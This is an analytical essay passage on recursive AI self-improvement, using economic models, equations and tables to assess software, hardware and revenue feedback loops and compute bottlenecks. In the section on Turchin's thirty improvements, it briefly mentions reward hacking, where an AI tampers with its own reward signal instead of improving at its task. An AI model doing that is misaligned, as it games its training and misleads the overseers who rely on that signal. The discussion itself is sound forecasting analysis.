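Let $h$ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, $x$ the spending on people and $y$ the spending on agents. If people find apples at rate $p$ and agents at rate $q$, the share of apples left on the tree is

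$$h\,e^{-px-qy}+(1-h)\,e^{-px}.$$

The first term stands for the low apples, which both the robot and people can pick, and the second for the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the robot can reach 60 per cent of the apples, and a unit of spending yields apples at a rate of 0.5 when spent on agents and 0.1 when spent on people.

| Total spending | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only | Apples left, best mix |
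|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| 5 | 45% | 61% | 43% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 10% |

The agents lead at first, but the people have overtaken them by the third row. Doubling the agents' budget from 10 to 20 achieves almost nothing, because the low branches are already bare. The best plan is to spend about 3.6 units on agents and the rest on people. The agents produce a one-off jump, after which people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit as they would have without a robot.

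Cunningham and Shetty estimated, very loosely, that in early 2026 an agent could improve well-studied software as much as a professional would in a week to a month. A second run of the same agent would add less.

Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In March 2026 he let an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking research. In the contest that produced Muon, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems contributed some of the changes. One saved about 1.2 per cent by using faster library code, and another saved about 0.9 per cent by merging two operations.

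Comparing those figures with Muon's 21 per cent is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon came early, when more large gains were left to find. The evidence also dates from the spring of 2026 or before, and the model implies that each new generation of AI will find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. Still, the model explains how AI could make real discoveries in AI research without yet replacing the people who do it.

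When an AI does AI research, some of the improvements it finds can make AI more capable. Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring this capability by time horizon, roughly the length of the tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Progress becomes explosive if doubling the time horizon lets an AI find enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the AI's present ability. If there are plenty, AI keeps improving. If there are very few, it stops improving until people find the deeper improvements.

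### The parts that AI does not improve

A loop can also stall because AI improves some parts of a system and not others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the parts and $A$ is the efficiency of the whole, then

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Each fraction is a cost. Suppose each part costs half a unit at first, so the whole costs one. If AI then makes the second part ten times as efficient, that part's cost falls to 0.05. The whole now costs 0.55 and is about 1.8 times as efficient as before.

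| Improvement in the second part | Improvement in the whole | Second part's share of the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 1% |
| Without limit | 2 times | 0% |

If the first part does not improve, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient. The last column also shows how the feedback loop weakens. A part's share of the cost equals the elasticity of the whole with respect to that part, so a one per cent improvement in the second part at first makes the whole 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the second part has improved tenfold, a further one per cent improvement adds only 0.09 per cent, so the feedback through this part has lost more than four-fifths of its strength. AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call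 a growth spurt.

A part can also have its own limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half of the chip's theoretical speed, its speed can at most double. AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's kernels 23 per cent faster. A kernel that started at half of the chip's limit could improve by that percentage three times, but a fourth improvement would exceed the limit.

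Growth seems likely to come in spurts because AI helps much more with some improvements than with others. Agents can easily test a new prompt or a faster way to run a finished model, but a new architecture or a change to the main training run is much harder to check because it may work in a small test and fail at full scale.

The part that AI cannot improve limits how much a spurt of improvement can achieve. If that part accounts for half of the cost, the gain is at most twofold, and if it accounts for 1 per cent, at most a hundredfold. People can also switch to working on whichever part is holding up the rest, and a later AI may learn to improve it. This limit is a strong objection to a runaway that relies on a few easily tested components, but a much weaker one if AI can do every kind of AI research.

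### When Burtsev's loop dies out

Burtsev's model, mentioned earlier for its threshold, also has a rule for when a loop stops amplifying itself. It follows a small improvement in AI's research ability through one cycle of development, and involves three quantities:

- The recursive gain, $a$, is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of extra capability, if nothing goes to waste.
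- The operational closure, $\chi$ (chi), is the fraction of that rise that survives reviewing, testing and training and reaches the next system.
- The hardening rate, $\sigma$ (sigma), is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of extra capability because the remaining problems are harder.

Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

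$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose an improvement could make research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain is realised, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. Dividing the remaining 3 per cent gain by the 2 per cent increase in difficulty gives 1.5, so the effect grows from one cycle to the next. If progress becomes 4 per cent harder instead, the result is 0.75 and the effect fades.

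The delay between an improvement and its return limits how fast growth can be, but does not change the threshold for a runaway. However much research a company does, an improvement cannot grow by more than a factor of $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$, the reproduction number, in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, growth is at most 2.25-fold a year.

To show how a loop ends, Burtsev puts capability on a scale from 0, for today's AI, to 1, for the most that the current approach to AI could ever achieve. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and greatly superhuman AI at 0.8. Progress becomes harder as capability approaches the limit, with the hardening rate rising from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 20 at nine-tenths of the way. Closure also rises as AI improves, but it can never exceed one, so the reproduction number must fall below one somewhere before the limit. That point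 can be calculated from Burtsev's formulas.

| Recursive gain | Where the loop amplifies itself | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | nowhere | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | from 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | from 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | from 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are not forecasts. Burtsev set the 24 years in the first row to match surveys of experts and chose the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, since no one has measured the recursive gain. In the third row, the loop dies out well before human-level AI, but that milestone still arrives 11 years earlier than it would have without any feedback. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start the loop again.

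Burtsev's model also complicates Hanson's argument about sharing. Suppose two laboratories each turn one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement for themselves and 0.4 for the other. Alone, each laboratory's gains would shrink with every round. But if both improve by one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, and their gains keep growing. Widely shared advances may therefore stop any one company from pulling ahead while helping the whole field accelerate.

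### More researchers, and a spurt that ends

Most of the evidence for falling returns comes from fields where the number of researchers grew slowly. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, the AI systems doing this research will outnumber the leading human researchers by orders of magnitude.

This could reverse the conclusion of the Princeton post. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to $\log A$, where $A$ is the number of AI researchers. Because there are $A$ researchers contributing, total yearly improvement is proportional to $A\log A$ rather than $\log A$. Growth is then eventually faster than any exponential, though it never reaches infinity in finite time.

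The apple-picking model suggests a limit to this reply. A thousand robots of the same height will clear the low branches sooner, but they still can't reach the top. The standard equation behind $r$ doesn't capture this limit, because it describes the state of software with a single number and treats AI researchers as interchangeable with human ones. Treating them as interchangeable is reasonable only if AI can make deep discoveries as well as it makes shallow ones. Until it can, a sceptic can accept a high historical value of $r$ and still doubt that AI's share of the work will have returns that high.

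Forethought argues that growth can go to infinity only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Any minimum time for training and testing therefore rules out a literal singularity, but capability might still rise by many orders of magnitude before levelling off. In the earlier example with $r$ at 0.8, software became about a thousand times better in 14 months, even though progress slowed throughout. So even if sceptics are right that no runaway will happen, AI could still change faster than companies or governments can respond.

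### Thirty small gains without a loop

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, Alexey Turchin takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that every way of improving an AI soon levels off, and he assumes that recursion adds nothing. But he counts about 30 ways, including faster processors, extra machines, more training data, better code and groups of cooperating AIs. If each one merely doubles an AI's power and the gains multiply, the total is

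$$2^{30}\approx 1.07\text{ billion}.$$

An AI that started at human level would then match a billion people, which Turchin calls a mild form of superintelligence.

The result is extremely sensitive to the size of each gain and to the number of gains that are really separate.

| Gain from each improvement | Total from 10 improvements | Total from 30 improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 17 times |
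| 20% | 6.2 times | 237 times |
| 50% | 58 times | about 192,000 times |
| 100% | 1,024 times | about 1.07 billion times |

Thirty is probably too many. The list includes reward hacking, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal instead of getting better at its task. It also counts extra computers and extra copies of the AI separately, although the copies need computers to run on.

The larger problem is that gains multiply only when each affects the whole job, as when a chip is twice as fast and a program needs half as many calculations. If a job has 30 parts that use equal resources and engineers double the efficiency of every part, the whole job becomes only twice as efficient. A billionfold gain in computing speed also would not make an AI a billion times as intelligent. Turchin himself notes that a chess program's rating rises extremely slowly as it gets more processors.

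The figure of a billion therefore has little support. Turchin's estimate that a few easy improvements could make an early human-level AI 10 to 1,000 times as capable requires much weaker assumptions. Ten independent gains of 50 per cent would make it about 58 times as capable, even if no improvement made the next one easier.

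## Does hardware limit the loop or strengthen it?

The case for a software runaway assumes that a company's AI researchers multiply while its stock of chips stays the same. Sceptics reply that these researchers would soon lack the chips to test their ideas. But AI might also design better chips and help to build more of them, which would make hardware part of the loop.

### More researchers on the same chips

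Suppose a company's chips can test 100 ideas a day. If AI researchers suggest 100,000 ideas a day instead of 100, the company can pick the most promising ones and design each test more carefully, but it still gets only 100 results a day. As good ideas get harder to find, it needs more tests for each improvement, and progress slows.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra tests. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $s$. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. Let $L$ be research labour and $K$ experimental compute, the compute spent on testing research ideas, with both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula for the pace of software progress is

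$$Y=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac1s.$$

When $s$ is exactly one, the formula becomes $\sqrt{LK}$. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows and compute does not.

| Research labour | $s=1$ | $s=0.83$ | $s=0.71$ | $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
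| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Without limit | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, progress has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, and argued that such a value would stop a software runaway before efficiency had improved tenfold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) reports that estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

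Even without a ceiling, fixed compute weakens the loop. To account for this, Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates of $r$, the returns to software research, by two-thirds, because they estimate that about two-thirds of AI research spending goes to compute. With that share, if $s$ is one, a thousand times as much labour raises research effort only tenfold.

### Could AI researchers manage with smaller tests?

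Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Those figures describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AIs doing research could also become cleverer and think faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

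Davidson's most important argument is that progress depends on the number of experiments, and better software reduces the compute each one needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many tests at that level. One objection is that the company needs tests close in size to its largest models, which are also growing. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the main limit, software progress should have slowed.

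Small tests can still mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size of a full one, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but that is a one-off gain. To avoid the limit for long, AI would have to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

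A reader commenting on Davidson's post raised a problem with the formula, which treats labour and compute alike. A company with today's staff and a single abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would make progress only a few times faster. The formula may work well for small changes but badly for thousandfold ones.

Davidson thinks that $s$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that the difference between these values has little effect until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner, because in the table the pace in the first column is already three times that in the second when labour has grown a thousandfold.

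### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure $s$ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They estimated how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to people.

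The first model used total research compute and gave an $s$ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute, so a fixed supply of chips would not prevent a runaway. The second model adjusted for the growing size of the largest training runs, so it in effect counted near-frontier experiments. It gave an $s$ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An $s$ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

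The same facts can support both answers because wages took a falling share of research spending throughout the period. The price of a calculation was also falling, so if researchers need calculations, the companies were replacing people with something cheaper. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, so if researchers need those experiments, the companies were spending more on something people could not replace.

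The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. The result would not be affected if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same amount every year, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time.

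The assumption weakens the second model the most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data contain no case in which a company ran more of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

They also find that if $s$ is below one, a software runaway would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce a runaway without help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

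### Gains that came with bigger training runs

Chips may limit software progress in another way, because some algorithms help only when a company trains large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

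The researchers trained small models with at most 29 million parameters and removed modern components one at a time. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, an older kind of network for text. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

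The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves and estimated a roughly 350-fold gain for an early Transformer at the training scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, added a 3.7-fold gain at that scale. The other changes together added a 2.6-fold gain.

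These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two changes that depend on scale account for 10.3 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. For a very small training run of $10^{16}$ calculations, Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain could have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from a decade of Moore's law.

This could make past software progress a poor guide to a future with fixed chips. Suppose researchers discover one algorithm and then only train larger models with it. Its advantage over the old algorithm keeps growing, so a chart shows steady software progress without any further discoveries. If the researchers stop adding chips, they keep the advantage they have, but the curve flattens. The finding also weakens Davidson's argument about the past ten years. Software progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer,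 but larger training runs may have produced much of that progress.

However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ calculations, while the conclusions concern training runs of up to about $10^{23}$. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning after the main training run, and a company might be able to improve both without larger runs. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress.

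Researchers also had little reason to look for gains at a fixed scale. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a method that worked only on small models would soon have lost its value. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, its researchers would presumably look for methods that worked on the chips it had. The public contest that produced Muon offers some evidence that they would find gains, because competitors limited to a small model cut its training time about 32-fold. Part of that gain came from using the chips better rather than doing fewer calculations, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to a large model.

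Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that, with compute fixed at $10^{18}$ calculations per run, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months since 2017 instead of every 7. Nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the Transformer. But Forethought adds that this dependence on scale could make a later runaway more likely. If larger machines make new kinds of algorithm useful, AI researchers who start work on much larger machines may find improvements that are unavailable today. They may also need less skill to recognise them, since even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

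Without new chips, a software loop would probably be considerably weaker, but the evidence does not show that it would stop. The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. The Epoch AI article leans towards the view that limited compute would strongly constrain progress, but gives about a 15 per cent chance of a similar gain.

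### Three loops instead of one

Both sides of this argument assume the number of chips stays fixed. But if the number of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a two-year loop will end with about eleven times as many chips as it started with, even if AI does nothing to help produce them.

AI could also speed up that growth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes separate loops through software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials, build the factories and run them. The table gives what Forethought describes as very rough estimates for each loop.

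| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate on its own | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a new model | about 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories and print chips | about 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 5 factors of ten |

The loops with the longest delays, chip technology and chip production, have the best chance of accelerating. Chip technology could accelerate because chip research has brought high returns in the past. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, and output would more than double if the robots also improved their own design. Scarce materials could weaken this effect, though Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

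Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because that research happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own work. Knowledge of chipmaking often passes from one specialist to another, and researchers have to test new manufacturing methods on physical equipment. The production loop also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

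There might be a short software explosion that slows down after about a thousandfold gain, followed later by slower growth through hardware. Or software and chip design might never accelerate enough by themselves, and the whole system would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up as AI takes over production. In either case, many companies and several countries would have to take part.

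### What AI has done in chip design

AI already does some of this design work. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. In 2024, Google reported that the blocks AlphaChip laid out for one of the company's AI chips had 6.2 per cent shorter wiring than in the engineers' layouts.

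A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, disputed the original result. It tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and an older search technique often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had given the system much less computing power than they had and had not first trained it on earlier chips. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of chips, which is good evidence that the system is useful, but does not show whether the older methods would have done as well with the same effort.

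AlphaEvolve, the Google system that improves programs, has also suggested a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. Engineers checked the change and added it to an upcoming chip design.

These gains are real but small compared with what a chip-technology loop would need. Shorter wires save some power and reduce signal delay, but cutting wire length by 6 per cent does not make a chip 6 per cent faster. Arranging the blocks is also only one step in making a chip, and saving several weeks there would not shorten the months of manufacturing that follow.

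### How long new hardware takes

A better algorithm can run on every chip a company owns, while a better chip design helps only the chips that factories have not yet made. Suppose a company has 100 chips and receives ten more each month. If the new chips are twice as fast, then after five months the company has the compute of 200 old chips, compared with 150 if the design had stayed the same. Doubling the speed of new chips has raised its total compute by only a third.

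Building a factory takes much longer than changing a design. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A data centre can be much quicker. In 2024, xAI fitted out its Colossus centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines on the site for some of the power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power projects completed in the United States in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation.

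AI might shorten some of these delays by planning construction or finding faster ways to build. It would have more difficulty speeding up steps that depend on permits, heavy equipment or waiting for a grid connection. A loop through new factories could contribute almost nothing in its first two years, even if it eventually became very strong.

### How far chips could improve

The physics of energy also limits the hardware loops. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that an ordinary computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

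$$E=kT\ln2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second on 700 watts. Each calculation therefore uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. If one calculation has to erase a few hundred bits, chips could become about a million times as efficient before they reached the limit. This agrees with Forethought's estimate of a millionfold improvement.

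Current chip technology would probably stop improving much earlier. Forethought expects about a 100-fold gain from it. In 2023, Anson Ho and two co-authors reached a similar figure, about 200-fold, for standard silicon chips, after allowing for the energy lost in switching, wiring and leakage. Going further would require a different technology, such as reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so could in principle pass even Landauer's limit.

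More energy would allow more chips. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billion-fold if solar panels in space captured all the Sun's output. The second increase is so large because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light.

Together, the limits on Earth would allow effective compute to grow by about 23 factors of ten. Forethought estimates that, if capability continued to rise with effective compute as it has in the past, software gains would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and chip-technology gains would equal about two. Physical limits rule out endless growth but are too distant to prevent a large acceleration.

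### Two weak loops can make a strong one

Software and hardware progress can accelerate together even when each is too weak to accelerate alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for accelerating growth in any number of fields that help one another. They put the strength of every effect into a table called a feedback matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one.

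Suppose that one per cent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6 per cent, and one per cent better hardware raises the yearly improvement in hardware by 0.4 per cent. Both figures are below one, so each field would slow down on its own. Now let one per cent better hardware also raise software's yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent, because it allows more experiments. Let one per cent better software raise hardware's yearly improvement by 0.5 per cent, because AI helps with chip design. The matrix is

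$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.5&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If software and hardware both get one per cent better, software's yearly improvement rises by $0.6+0.3=0.9$ per cent and hardware's by $0.5+0.4=0.9$ per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows.

If the cross-effects are 0.5 and 0.6 instead, the matrix becomes

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

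When both fields get 1 per cent better, software's yearly improvement now rises by 1.1 per cent and hardware's by 1 per cent. Eventually, hardware improves by about 0.91 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in software. Each field's yearly improvement then rises about 1.06 times as fast, in percentage terms, as its level. This ratio is the eigenvalue, and growth accelerates because it is above 1.

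For two fields with self-effects $a$ and $d$ and cross-effects $b$ and $c$, the dominant eigenvalue is

$$\frac{a+d}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{a-d}{2}\right)^2+bc}.$$

As long as $a$ and $d$ are both below one, this exceeds one when $bc>(1-a)(1-d)$. In the example, the right side is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The first pair of cross-effects multiplies to 0.15, which is too low, and the second to 0.30, which is high enough. If either cross-effect is zero, the two fields cannot accelerate together, however large the other is, so AI research has to lead to better or more chips as well as benefit from them.

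Growth can accelerate slowly even after the loop passes the threshold. If software efficiency is tripling every year and the eigenvalue is 1.06, the growth rate takes about eight years to double. Software would be about 200,000 times as efficient by then, but mostly because it was already improving quickly. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build factories.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. Their model reached infinite growth within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other fields was. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and sceptics doubt that automation of physical work and chip production will advance so quickly.

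### Revenue that buys more chips

A company can buy more chips with the money its AI earns, so it does not have to design or build them itself. Better AI attracts more customers, and the company spends their payments on more compute, which helps it improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside individual companies.

The company can put the extra compute back into the loop by training larger models, or by running more experiments and more AI researchers to find better algorithms. The table follows a one per cent rise in capability through each route, using invented figures. It assumes that the company's compute and data eventually grow in proportion to its revenue. It also assumes that making algorithms one per cent better speeds up their yearly improvement by 0.5 per cent, which in the long run doubles the effect of any boost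 to research.

| Route | What follows from 1% more capability | Further gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI does better research | 0.75% more improvement each year, and eventually 1.5% better algorithms | 0.60% |
| Revenue pays for larger training runs and more data | 0.5% more revenue | 0.20% |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.5% more revenue, 0.3% more improvement each year, and eventually 0.6% better algorithms | 0.24% |
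| All three | | 1.04% |

The research route alone returns 0.6 per cent for every one per cent, so growth would fade. Adding the two revenue routes brings the total above one per cent, so growth accelerates. A software loop too weak to sustain growth on fixed chips could therefore sustain it in a company that reinvests its income. But the revenue routes take longer, because the company has to find customers, collect the money and wait for its chips.

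The size of the revenue effect is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is a notable exception. But investors fund most of the companies' spending, so budgets depend largely on what investors expect AI to earn later. Compute can therefore grow faster than revenue for a while, and it can stop growing suddenly if those expectations fall.

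A loop through the whole economy would be larger but seems weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Chip supply also limits the economy-wide loop. One company can buy more chips without greatly changing their price, but if every company tries to, prices rise until somebody builds more factories.

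### Experiments that could settle the dispute

It is hard to tell from past spending how well labour can replace compute, because companies increased both together. A company could learn more by randomising compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, and also varying the number of researchers. It could then compare teams that got only extra researchers with teams that got only extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making this test cheaper by using AI researchers in place of people. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

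Asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice as much labour would reveal very little about $s$. For every value of $s$ in the table at the start of this section, doubling labour makes progress between 1.33 and 1.41 times as fast, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell those figures apart. With a hundred times as much labour, the predictions range from 2 to 10 times as fast.

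As an experiment, a company could increase the number of AI researchers on a small project a hundredfold, which it couldn't do with human researchers. It would have to count the computing power that runs the AI researchers separately from the computing power that tests their ideas, because both draw on the same supply of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI published how much its software improved as that share grew, and how many experiments it gave up, outsiders would have better evidence about $s$ than they can get from ten years of data on wages and chip prices.

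Larger versions of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues would help answer the separate question of whether new algorithms need bigger training runs. Researchers could give one team a fixed limit on the size of its runs, let another team's limit grow, and test both teams' discoveries in smaller and larger runs. If the team with the fixed limit kept finding improvements that also worked in large models, a shortage of chips would be a much weaker obstacle to a software runaway.

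## Can an AI improve its world model without waiting for the world?

Faster chips and better algorithms help an AI reason about information it already has. But a driverless taxi that hasn't been told a bridge closed this morning will plan a route over it, however fast it thinks. Some sceptics therefore expect a shortage of observations to hold back a self-improving AI even if it has plenty of compute. Others reply that people have already recorded far more than any AI has learned from, and that a better learner would need fewer new observations.

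### Why long plans need an accurate world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have a world model. Such an agent cannot do without one by simply learning which action works in each situation.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions, and the odds of each action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but for every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

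An observer can then work out how the environment behaves by giving the agent different goals and watching its choices. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times and must first choose one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. A competent robot will choose the more likely one. The observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 60 and finding where the robot's choice switches. The robot could not choose well every time unless its behaviour somehow reflected how likely the door is to open.

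If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate that the agent's choices reveal, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table shows the largest possible error for an agent that achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate.

| Longest goals the agent can handle | Error for an event with a 50% chance | Error for an event with a 1% chance |
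|---|---|---|
| 11 sub-goals | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 sub-goals | 7.5 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 sub-goals | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

Goals about a hundred times as long therefore require a world model about ten times as accurate. For a nearly perfect agent, the error falls faster than this as goals get longer. The last column shows that an agent can be good at 101-step goals and still have little idea whether a one-in-a-hundred accident ever happens.

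The result does not apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities. They also tested agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model from agents that did well on average.

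The proof does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include nearly every real one, and it does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Still, it gives a good reason to think that AI cannot become dependable at long tasks in a field without learning how that field works. Richens and colleagues conclude that where an agent cannot learn this in advance, it will have to learn some of it while acting, and the pace of real events will limit how fast it learns.

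### Old data, practice and new observations

A taxi company could improve its AI's world model by studying its existing records more closely. Last year's journeys might show that rain slows traffic most near schools, a pattern nobody has looked for, and finding it takes only compute. But if no taxi has ever entered a district, the records may contain nothing about its roads.

The AI can also practise in a simulation, going through a million near-collisions without hurting anyone. This teaches it how to act under the conditions built into the simulator. If the programmers made the simulated ice less slippery than real ice, the AI will learn to brake too late, and more practice in the simulation will not correct the mistake.

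This problem doesn't arise in board games because the rules fully determine the result of every move. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, by playing against itself, surpassed the best chess program of the time within hours.
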